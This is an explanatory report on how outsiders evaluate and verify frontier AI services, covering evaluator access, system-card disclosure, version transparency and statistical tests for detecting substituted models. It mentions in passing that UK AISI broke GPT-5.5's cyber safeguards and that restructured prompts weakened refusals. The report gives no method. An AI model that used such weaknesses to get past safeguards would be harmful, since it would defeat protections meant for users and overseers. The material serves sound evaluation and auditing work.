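*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

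Charnock and colleagues warn that if evaluators get access 20 business days before release, the model may change significantly in that time, and the version they tested may be too unlike the deployed one. A developer could avoid this by freezing the model and its safeguards for the whole period, but would then have to release the model about a month after finishing it. Most developers would probably resist that delay unless their competitors had to accept it too.

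SecureBio had about a week in total to test two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and its access ended two weeks before OpenAI published the system card. Further testing during those two weeks would have been useful even if the weights were still changing.

The conflict is less severe if evaluators choose which version to test based on the claim they are checking. They could spend several weeks measuring capability on an early checkpoint without safeguards, since those results carry over fairly well, and then repeat a few of the tests on the final weights. Tests of safeguards would have to wait for the final configuration, but they can find serious problems quickly. UK AISI needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so even a few days with the repaired version would have been a meaningful check. Failing to break it in that time would have been weaker evidence, because the repair had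 already removed the easiest attack.

Developers can offer this combination without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues list early checkpoints, helpful-only models and the ability to switch off classifiers as forms of "black-box" access, in which evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Offering it mainly requires staff time and, for the final tests, some delay.

### Applying STREAM's rule to the GPT-5.5 system card

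STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of METR and SecureBio, wrote it after consulting 23 experts. To earn minimum credit under rule 3(i), a developer must state which versions it used for each evaluation, whether any was identical to the one it deployed, and whether each had the full set of safeguards or a reduced one.

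If one of the tested versions was identical to the deployed model, meeting the minimum is enough for full credit. Otherwise, the developer must also estimate the difference in capability between the tested and deployed versions. There is no established way to do this, so McCaslin and colleagues accept several methods. The developer could run both versions on a benchmark hard enough to distinguish them, or describe how their training differed and what effect this might have had. A brief description in words is also acceptable.

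The biology section of the GPT-5.5 system card contains three groups of results, and not all of them meet the rule. OpenAI labels the results of its own tests only as "GPT-5.5", without saying in that section whether the tested weights were identical to the deployed ones or which safeguards were active. Elsewhere in the card, it attributes its results on AI self-improvement to "final checkpoints", so it may have used final weights for biology as well. But readers should not have to guess, so these results do not earn even minimum credit.

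OpenAI's account of SecureBio's tests is much better. It gives the number of checkpoints, the dates and the state of the filters, and makes clear that neither checkpoint was the deployed model, which meets the minimum. Full credit depends on whether "differ slightly" is an adequate description of the difference. A lenient marker could accept it, but a stricter one would object that it does not mention capability, since a slight change in training can have a large effect on one particular skill. The stricter reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

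OpenAI describes the main checkpoint it gave CAISI as "representative", which could mean identical to the launch version or merely similar. It discloses that the other checkpoint had reduced refusals, but it doesn't estimate how either differed from the deployed model. This disclosure falls just short of the minimum, which OpenAI could have met by adding a sentence saying whether the weights were the same.

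A developer can satisfy STREAM's rule with a vague phrase, and the estimate it requires covers capability but not behaviour, which is more likely to change with late adjustments. A separate rule, 3(ii), calls for developers to report which safeguards were active during each test and how hard the testers tried to get around them. This information would help a reader interpret SecureBio's refusal results, but the rule doesn't require anyone to test the final safeguards.

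SecureBio's published report covers only the two pre-release checkpoints. Repeating its tests on the deployed model would give a much better estimate of how much that model differs from them than the word "slightly". SecureBio ran its virology test at least ten times and reported a margin of only 0.3 percentage points, so a repeat could probably reveal a change of one or two points.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

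OpenAI told METR that it was providing the final checkpoint, but METR had little means of checking this because, like Arena, it saw only the model's output. SecureBio's checkpoints and the word "slightly" were similarly hard to verify, because only OpenAI could compare the files. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often cannot verify the information developers give them. There is no sign that OpenAI misled either organisation, but both were in a similar position to Kingspan's customers, who could not tell from the 2014 test reports that the board was a trial version.

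Once a developer withdraws a pre-release checkpoint, outsiders also can't repeat tests on it to check a surprising result or measure how much the released model differs. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to the same version after newer ones replace it.

Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that it understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

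A system card may also leave out some of what an evaluator found. SecureBio reported that changing how a prompt was structured could weaken the checkpoints' refusals. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work omits this, though it says that SecureBio had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks and was unsure how the safeguards would hold up. Readers can spot the omission only because SecureBio published its own report. OpenAI summarised CAISI's biology tests in one sentence, saying that they did not indicate a broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security compared with a helpful-only version of GPT-5.

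Even a test of the final checkpoint can soon go out of date. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. By 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT used a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the coding tool Codex still used the older one under the same name.

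## AI services that change after their evaluation

In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall examined how much outsiders can learn about changes like the one to GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no provider that gives outsiders a way to confirm that its safety report describes the system now answering requests.

### A scorecard for nine providers and seven hosts

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and safety reports. They scored seven hosting services, which run models from several developers, on four separate questions.

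One person did all the scoring, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary customer access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so a second rater might well have reached somewhat different totals. The findings that every provider scored zero on a question are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one, and a single counterexample would have overturned it.

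| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that users can call | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1 (partly) |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
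| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

Providers scored 16.4 points on average. OpenAI had the most, with 23, but Cohere did slightly better as a percentage because it has no comparable chatbot and two questions did not apply to it. Meta came last with 8, perhaps partly because its hosted service was in preview or behind a waiting list for some of the study. The individual answers matter more than the ranking, because some points are for practices that do not help testers find out which model they tested, such as giving long notice before retiring a model.

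The changelogs mostly announce new models and prices. Only three or four providers describe how an existing model's behaviour has changed (the study gives both figures, and its tables do not settle which is right). Two providers flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running, so a regulator who sees it misbehave can't tell whether software built on the company's API has the same fault.

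### Names that stay the same while the model changes

A version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the model stays the same. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an earlier scorecard, set a stricter requirement that developers guarantee a model with a fixed version number will not change, and label any name whose underlying model could change as "latest" or "unstable".

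DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024. Over nineteen months, the name pointed to a succession of models across ten releases. DeepSeek listed these changes in its release notes, but if a researcher published a score for "deepseek-chat" without a date, readers could not tell which model the score belonged to.

Groq, which hosts Llama models, automatically sends requests for some old Llama names to newer versions. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used identifiers that contain no date but still refer to fixed snapshots. Customers therefore have to read the documentation to find out whether the model behind a name can change.

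A model can also remain available on another company's service after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. This gives evaluators more time to repeat an old test, although Amazon's configuration may differ from Anthropic's.

### Tracing a safety report to a snapshot

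OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. OpenAI's API customers can call a dated snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the results. An auditor who repeated the tests on the dated snapshot and got a different score could not tell whether OpenAI had tested another version or had run the tests differently. OpenAI could have removed most of this uncertainty by naming the snapshot in the card.

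Anthropic came closest to meeting this requirement. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations were run on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures were the highest results from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes similar exceptions. Most of the results came from final snapshots, but experts probing the model for help with biological weapons generally used an earlier version that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar capabilities but did not compare them directly.

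The provider's interface may return an exact model name with each answer. But the provider supplies that name, and outsiders have no public way to check the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it.

Replicate goes further than the other companies in the study by identifying each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available. An evaluator who records the hash can later call that version again, and a customer can check whether the version they are offered has the same hash. Replicate scored three out of four, the same as five other hosts, because the scorecard gives the same point for any fixed identifier.

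Abraham and Bucknall conclude that providers could tie test results to fixed versions if they chose to. Replicate's service is good evidence that a company can label and preserve versions commercially. It is weaker evidence that customers can verify which version answered them. Nobody can calculate a hash from a model's answers, so customers still have to trust Replicate to run the deployment it names.

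Testing the service independently may also breach its terms of use. Cohere expressly restricts benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think the wording of these restrictions could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic auditor.

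### Why missing proof is not evidence of a switch

A provider that published no proof would score zero for outside verification whether it had never altered a snapshot since testing it or swapped models every night. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct or deceptive intent.

The zeros also do not suggest that providers neglect safety testing, since six of the nine document new evaluations for major releases. A provider might publish no proof for ordinary reasons, such as keeping its systems confidential or little customer demand. The finding against Kingspan rested on emails and test records that showed what it had sold and what its staff knew. Comparable evidence about an AI service has to come from its behaviour or the provider's own account.

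### Comparing hosted models with the published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run their own copy and compare it with a commercial service. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in summer 2024 for 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by a particular company. They asked every endpoint to continue passages from Wikipedia, and also gave the smaller models coding and general instruction tasks. They then tested statistically whether the answers could have come from Meta's published weights. An endpoint passed if its answers matched those from either the full-precision weights or a common 16-bit version.

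| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that Together received no results before publication.

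The test detected differences at 11 endpoints but could not identify their causes. A host might have stored the weights at lower precision, trained them further, added a hidden watermark to the answers or applied the sampling settings wrongly. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Perplexity may have substituted a different model, but it could also have run the right weights at a lower temperature than the user had requested, which would make the answers more repetitive. In the published examples, Perplexity's three continuations of one passage all named the same publisher and year, while the reference answers varied more.

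A detectable difference also does not necessarily make a service worse. On the coding task, endpoints whose answers differed more tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. All of these results are dated, since they concern two-year-old models and hosts that may have changed their software many times.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same statistical test to eight model configurations from three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed from the official models' on both a mathematics test and a science test. These results are a poor guide to what large hosts do, because an unofficial reseller can profit directly from substituting a cheaper model. According to the paper, passing the statistical test does not certify a service, because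 the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

A failed test can be misleading too. According to *AgentProv* (2026), tests based on written answers can wrongly flag an honest host for swapping the model when the host has only added a system prompt. Some of the 11 endpoints might have failed for this reason. *KBF* (2026), by contrast, counts retrieval and tools as part of the service being compared, so a reseller that secretly connects a model to a database is no longer offering the same endpoint. This definition seems right for deciding whether a published score applies to a service, because an added prompt or database can change the score, but it is too broad for deciding whether a host has lied about which model it runs.

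### A fault that changed Claude's answers

In August and early September 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes by 12 September and considered the matter resolved on 17 September. Anthropic published a detailed explanation, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the same day.

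Three bugs caused the trouble. The earliest, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for prompts of a different length. Another began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that used Google's TPU chips, which led to errors as the model generated text. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip and tried to keep them equivalent, but each needed its own optimisations. An evaluator whose requests all went to one kind of chip could miss a fault on another.

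The routing bug affected customers unevenly. According to Anthropic, it misdirected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and about 30% of the people who used the Claude Code programming tool during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18%, so an evaluator who sent 1,000 requests there at the peak would have expected about two to be misdirected. The actual number would probably have been none or several, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

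Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately lowered quality to save computing power. In a statement quoted by InfoQ (2025), the company said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed the bugs alone. Outsiders could not verify the denial, but the bugs are a plausible explanation for the complaints, and Anthropic gave specific dates and figures for them. Rules requiring providers to announce deliberate changes would not have warned customers about this one, because Anthropic did not know about it at first.

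### Two products with the same weights

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A hash of the weights alone could not distinguish the two products, even though they may respond very differently to the same request.

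Anthropic had introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for certain topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. The programming interface blocks the request and returns a reason by default, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

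One safeguard initially limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building advanced AI models, such as designing the systems used to train them. A commenter in *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion, quoted the original system card: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic updated the card to describe a replacement that hands such requests to an Opus model. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on these tasks at launch could have measured a deliberately weakened model without any sign of it in the answers. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, so it was not a silent update, but users could not tell when it applied.

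Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 temporarily. Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that it returned on 1 July with a new classifier but the same name. The new classifier may explain why Arena stopped counting earlier votes for Fable 5 on some leaderboards.

### How to rank a service that falls back to another model

Anthropic said in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. On benchmarks, the share depended heavily on the subject. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the lowest figure below, for a test of professional work. The Terminal-Bench figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites Anthropic's system card, and the others come from an AI newsletter article, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

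| Test of Fable 5 | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench (coding) | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Evaluators disagreed about how to score these cases. Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers towards Fable 5's result and placed Fable 5 first on its index with a score of 64.9. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

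Fallback made little difference to Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without, ranking 94th. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

The combined score describes what users get in Anthropic's apps, where fallback is automatic. The score that treats refusals as failures describes what developers get when they use the programming interface without turning on fallback. Neither score measures how good Fable 5's own science answers would be without the classifiers, and at the time outsiders could not test Mythos 5 independently to find out.

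The evaluators also reported separate Agents' Last Exam results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself. It passed 22.8% of them, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate fell to 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, and the combined result was 22.0%. These rates imply that Opus 4.8 took part in only about 15% of the scored tasks, so the 35% reported elsewhere probably refers to a different set. Scoring only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone shows the model's own performance more clearly, but leaves out many of the science tasks that a biologist would care about.

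The evaluators had to do extra work to separate the two models' answers. When Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Anyone who read only the answers would have attributed all of them to Fable 5.

Combined scores are a fair way to rank a service whose customers get the same fallback, provided the leaderboard labels them as combined and gives the share of fallback answers for each subject. Artificial Analysis has since partly done this. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* labels the Fable 5.1 entries with "Default Fallback" and the reasoning level. For its September evaluation of Fable 5.1, it also reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output, measured by the amount of text.

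By then the fallback could be Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5. If Anthropic improves the fallback model, Fable's combined score can rise without a change to Fable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes a similar point about the classifiers, which Anthropic can adjust at any time. An evaluator would therefore need to record the fallback model and the classifier version as well as the name "Fable 5.1", but customers may be unable to look up the classifier version.

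A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index in June and 62 in September. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September but 53 in a later comparison with Opus 5. Opus 5's score fell from 63 to 51 over the same period, which suggests that Artificial Analysis had made the index harder rather than that both models had become worse.

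## Experiments on detecting a substituted AI model

Gao and colleagues could not say whether any of the 11 mismatched Llama services had swapped models. Researchers who swap the models themselves can count how often a test gives the wrong answer.

### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so one answer seldom identifies it. But every model gives each possible answer a certain probability, and an auditor can ask whether a service's answers fit the probabilities of the model it claims to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set this up as a choice between two hypotheses:

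$$H_0:\ P_{\text{service}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x) \ \text{ for every prompt } x$$

$$H_1:\ P_{\text{service}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{claimed}}(y \mid x) \ \text{ for some prompt } x$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The auditor starts by assuming that the provider is honest ($H_0$) and rejects this only if it would make the collected answers very unlikely.

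The auditor makes a false accusation by rejecting $H_0$ when the provider is serving the claimed model, and misses a substitution by failing to reject $H_0$ when the provider is serving something else. The auditor decides in advance what rate of false accusations to accept, usually 5% of audits of honest services. The test's power is the share of substitutions it detects at that rate. For a given test and number of answers, making one error rarer makes the other more common.

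### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Gao and colleagues based their test on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the claimed model. If the service runs the claimed model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble each other.

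To measure resemblance, Gao and colleagues line up two answers and count the positions at which they have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. If $k$ is this count, $r$ and $r'$ are two reference answers, and $s$ and $s'$ are two service answers, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(r,r')] + E[k(s,s')] - 2E[k(r,s)]$$

where $E$ means the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure how well each set of answers agrees with itself, and the last measures how well the sets agree with each other. The result is zero for identical distributions and usually grows as they move apart.

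Suppose an auditor asks for a colour and an animal, and collects four answers from each side.

| Source | Answers |
|---|---|
| Reference copy | red fox, red fox, red dog, blue fox |
| Service | blue cat, blue cat, blue dog, red cat |

The four reference answers form six pairs, which contain six matching words in total, an average of 1 per pair. The service answers also average 1. The 16 pairs of one reference answer and one service answer contain seven matches, an average of 0.4375. The squared MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4375 = 1.125.

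To find out whether 1.125 is surprisingly large, the auditor pools the eight answers and calculates the same value for each of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four. If both sides run the same model, all 70 divisions are equally likely. Four of them give a value of 1.125 or more, so the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme under $H_0$, is 4/70, or 5.7%. This is just above the 5% threshold, so the auditor cannot reject $H_0$, even though the service named a cat three times and the reference copy never did.

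Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each of the two models being compared, and compared only answers to the same prompt. In their simulations, the test caught a median of 77.4% of quantized or watermarked versions. It caught every swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where it caught about 75% of swaps for some pairs.

### Which substitutions each method caught

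Cai and colleagues compared several methods, concentrating on quantized models, whose answers differ only slightly from those of the originals.

| Method | Substitute is a different model | Substitute is a quantized copy |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | About 98% accuracy in an earlier study | 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | Answers often name the family and developer | Under 5% success on size or precision |
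| MMD test | Nearly every swap caught by Gao and colleagues | Under 20% caught for smaller models |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 78.2% for Llama 3 70B, 62.8% for Llama 3 8B | 77.8% for quantized Llama 3 70B |

The classifiers were trained on 10,000 answers from each version of each model, so they probably didn't fail for lack of examples. Benchmarks would reveal that a provider had replaced a large model with a small one, but they are little help in detecting a change in precision. The quantized Llama 3 70B scored higher than the original on a graduate-level science test, 33.2% to 29.6%. If the provider does not disclose its temperature setting, an auditor also can't tell whether a low score comes from a worse model or from more random answers.

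For smaller models, the power of the MMD test was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an honest provider. Its power was higher for larger models, but fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. The results for smaller models are hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' median power of 77.4%, which also covered 8-bit models. At the very least, the test's power on one set of models and prompts does not reliably predict its power on another.

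An auditor cannot reliably replace statistical tests with a word-for-word comparison of answers at temperature zero, because differences in chips and software can change the answers even when the model is the same. Cai and colleagues tried this comparison with 100 prompts on two open models, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies.

Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues found that checking these probabilities was the strongest software method, because even quantization changes them noticeably. However, they also varied somewhat between chips and software versions running the same weights, and the auditor needs a reference copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock did not report these probabilities.

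Secure hardware that signs a statement of which weights it is running would detect both kinds of substitution. It reduced the total output speed of Llama 3 8B by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. The slowdown seems tolerable, but the provider has to install the hardware.

### Honest services that fail the test

Under the hypothesis $H_0$, the claimed model has one fixed set of probabilities, but an honest provider can run the same weights in many configurations, each with its own probabilities.

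*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, services in which a model reads, edits and runs code for the customer. The provider usually controls the configuration. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, the paper lists nine configurations that an honest provider might use, based on the model's documentation and common practice. These include presets with and without reasoning, added system prompts, 8-bit versions, and project notes that the provider inserts into the prompt.

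They then ran six existing tests on honest services, comparing each service with the default configuration. Every test wrongly reported a substitution in at least one of the nine configurations. Three of the tests, including Gao and colleagues' MMD test, did so in every audit of a service with reasoning switched off.

The problem with these tests was that they compared their evidence with the default configuration alone. When Lu and colleagues did the same with their own evidence, they falsely accused 68.6% of honest Qwen services, compared with 1.4% when they checked the same evidence against all nine configurations. Across seven other models, the false accusation rate ranged from 5.6% to 86.8% with the default alone and from 0% to 7.1% with the full list of configurations.

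Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with different tests in *API-TAIL*. They tested commercial services that host two open models, using a list of 16 to 19 permitted configurations. When they left settings that discourage repetition off the list, they falsely flagged one service, run by the model's own developer, in 26.9% of audits. Including those settings reduced the figure to 3.5%.

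Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, studied resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. Their test sends a service five requests to pick a letter, number or colour, repeats each 50 times, and compares how often each choice comes up. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time as long as the configuration stayed the same. But when they made large changes to the configuration of GPT-6 Sol, such as giving it a persona, the genuine model failed every audit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes.

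### Why more data or a looser tolerance does not help

When Lu and colleagues tested the open models against only the default configuration, collecting more answers made false accusations more common, though it normally makes a statistical test more reliable. The rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four. When they included every permitted configuration, the rate never exceeded 3.9%.

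This happens because the auditor's $H_0$ is false for an honest service in another configuration. Suppose a model uses the word "certainly" in 10% of its answers by default and in 12% with a permitted system prompt. With 100 answers, the sampling error is about three percentage points, so the auditor would detect the difference in only about one audit in ten. With 10,000 answers, the error is about 0.3 points, and the auditor would almost always reject $H_0$. The auditor could then correctly conclude that the answers do not come from the default configuration, but not that the provider had swapped the model.

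To avoid accusing honest services, Lu and colleagues tried ignoring small differences from the default. They chose the smallest tolerance that let all nine honest configurations of Qwen3.5-27B pass. With this tolerance, the test caught none of three altered versions of the model and, averaged across all substitutes, detected the substitution in only 26.3% of audits.

The altered versions were closer to the default than some honest services were. Their median distances on a standardised scale were between 1.7 and 3.1, compared with 4.6 to 13.5 for three honest configurations. Switching reasoning off affects everything a coding agent does, but a small change to the weights may hardly show in its work. One of the three altered versions no longer refused harmful requests. That change matters far more for a safety certificate than a new system prompt does, but any tolerance wide enough to accept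 the honest services would also have accepted this version.

### Testing against every permitted configuration

Lu and colleagues' solution is to make the list of permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor runs the genuine model on coding tasks in each configuration and records its behaviour, such as how often it tests its work and how many calls it makes. The auditor then gives the service similar tasks and some separate questions, and combines all the evidence into a p-value for each configuration. The auditor rejects the claim only if every configuration has a p-value of 5% or less.

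This rule limits false accusations because an honest service is running in one of the listed configurations. To accuse it, the auditor would have to reject all of them, including the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time however different the others are. The evidence must also be combined within each configuration. Otherwise, a substitute could pass because its coding style fitted one configuration and its answers to the separate questions fitted another.

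Lu and colleagues tested the method in 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. It caught 97% of substitutes on average, with false accusations held to 1%. It was weakest on merged models, which blend the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model. Some blends of Devstral, a coding model, with its predecessor changed the agent's behaviour less than the permitted configurations did.

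No better statistics could completely remove this weakness. Lu and colleagues prove that, for any test that keeps false accusations to a rate $\alpha$ in every permitted configuration,

$$\Pr(\text{substitute rejected}) \leq \alpha + \min_g d(S, g)$$

where $d(S,g)$ is the total variation distance between the substitute and the genuine model in configuration $g$. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any possible outcome of the audit. If a substitute behaves almost exactly like the genuine model in even one permitted configuration, the test can catch it hardly more often than it accuses honest providers. Adding a configuration to the list can only lower the limit.

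A longer list of permitted configurations can make substitution harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the MMD test to accept every permitted configuration, its power to detect providers that answer 10% of requests with another model fell to zero. Their own method did better. A permitted change of settings makes all the answers slightly more or less probable under the claimed model, while partial substitution adds a few very improbable ones. The method corrects for the overall shift, then counts the outliers. It flagged a service with more than five to eight outliers in 200 answers, depending on the model and type of request.

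When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, this method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in fees per audit. It had difficulty detecting the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it caught that release at most 7% of the time, even when the release supplied a quarter of the answers.

### What an auditor needs from a certificate

To check a service against its certificate, an auditor needs a reference for the model the laboratory tested and a list of the configurations the certificate permits, so a score attached to the name "GPT-5.5" is not enough.

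For an open model, the published weights can serve as the reference. For a closed model, Lu and colleagues used answers from an outside service they trusted to run it, as did Miao and colleagues, who usually used the developer's own service. This works for checking a reseller but not the developer, because comparing the developer's service with itself would not detect a change made before the comparison began.

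An evaluator could get round this by recording reference answers during the original evaluation. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 answers for each model and reused them in later audits. This cost less than $1 for each of the four models they priced. An organisation such as METR could do the same during pre-release access to a model, then later test whether the public service gives similar answers. A match would be useful evidence but could not prove that the weights were identical.

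Deciding which configurations to permit takes judgement as well as measurement. Lu and colleagues allowed official 8-bit versions of Qwen3.5-27B but treated the official 4-bit version as a substitute. Another auditor could decide differently, so a provider can't know whether it is complying unless the certificate lists the permitted configurations. The list serves the same purpose as the limits on product changes that ISO's draft lets a scheme set.

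A certifier also has to check that its test results apply to every configuration it lists. A service that runs Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning is honestly serving that model, but the model may score much lower on a mathematics test than it would with reasoning. If the laboratory tested the model only with reasoning, confirming the model's identity would not show that the score applies without reasoning. The safest list therefore contains only configurations that the laboratory tested, or to which it has good evidence that its results apply. This list would usually be shorter than one meant only to identify the model, so substitutes would also be easier to detect.

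Even with a good reference and list, an auditor cannot tell from a failed test what caused the failure. The failure justifies asking the provider for its configuration and records, but not yet accusing it of swapping the model.

### From laboratory detection rates to live services

A detection rate is the chance that a test will catch a substitute. A customer whose supplier has failed the test wants to know the chance that the supplier is cheating, which also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a test catches 97% of substitutes and wrongly flags 1% of honest services, as in Lu and colleagues' average result. If 100 out of 10,000 services use a substitute, the test will flag 97 of those and 99 honest ones, so about half of the flagged services will be honest. If half of all services use a substitute, only about 1% of the flagged services will be honest.

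The experiments cannot show how often sellers substitute models in practice, because the researchers choose the substitution rate. The real rate probably varies widely between parts of the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, one unofficial reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A failed test is stronger evidence of substitution by a seller of that kind than by a large host with little to gain from it.

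Repeated audits raise the risk of a false accusation. An auditor who tests an honest service every month, with a 5% chance of falsely accusing it each time, has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Lu and colleagues describe a way to combine successive audits that keeps the total risk at 5%, provided each round uses fresh data.

Researchers are also less sure which model is actually running when they test commercial services. Lu and colleagues ran the open models themselves, but reached their five closed models through a commercial gateway and had to rely on the model names listed there. Mei and colleagues classified 26 commercial services as honest based on documentation and a short check of their settings. If a few of those services secretly used substitutes, the low rate of false alarms would partly reflect missed substitutions.

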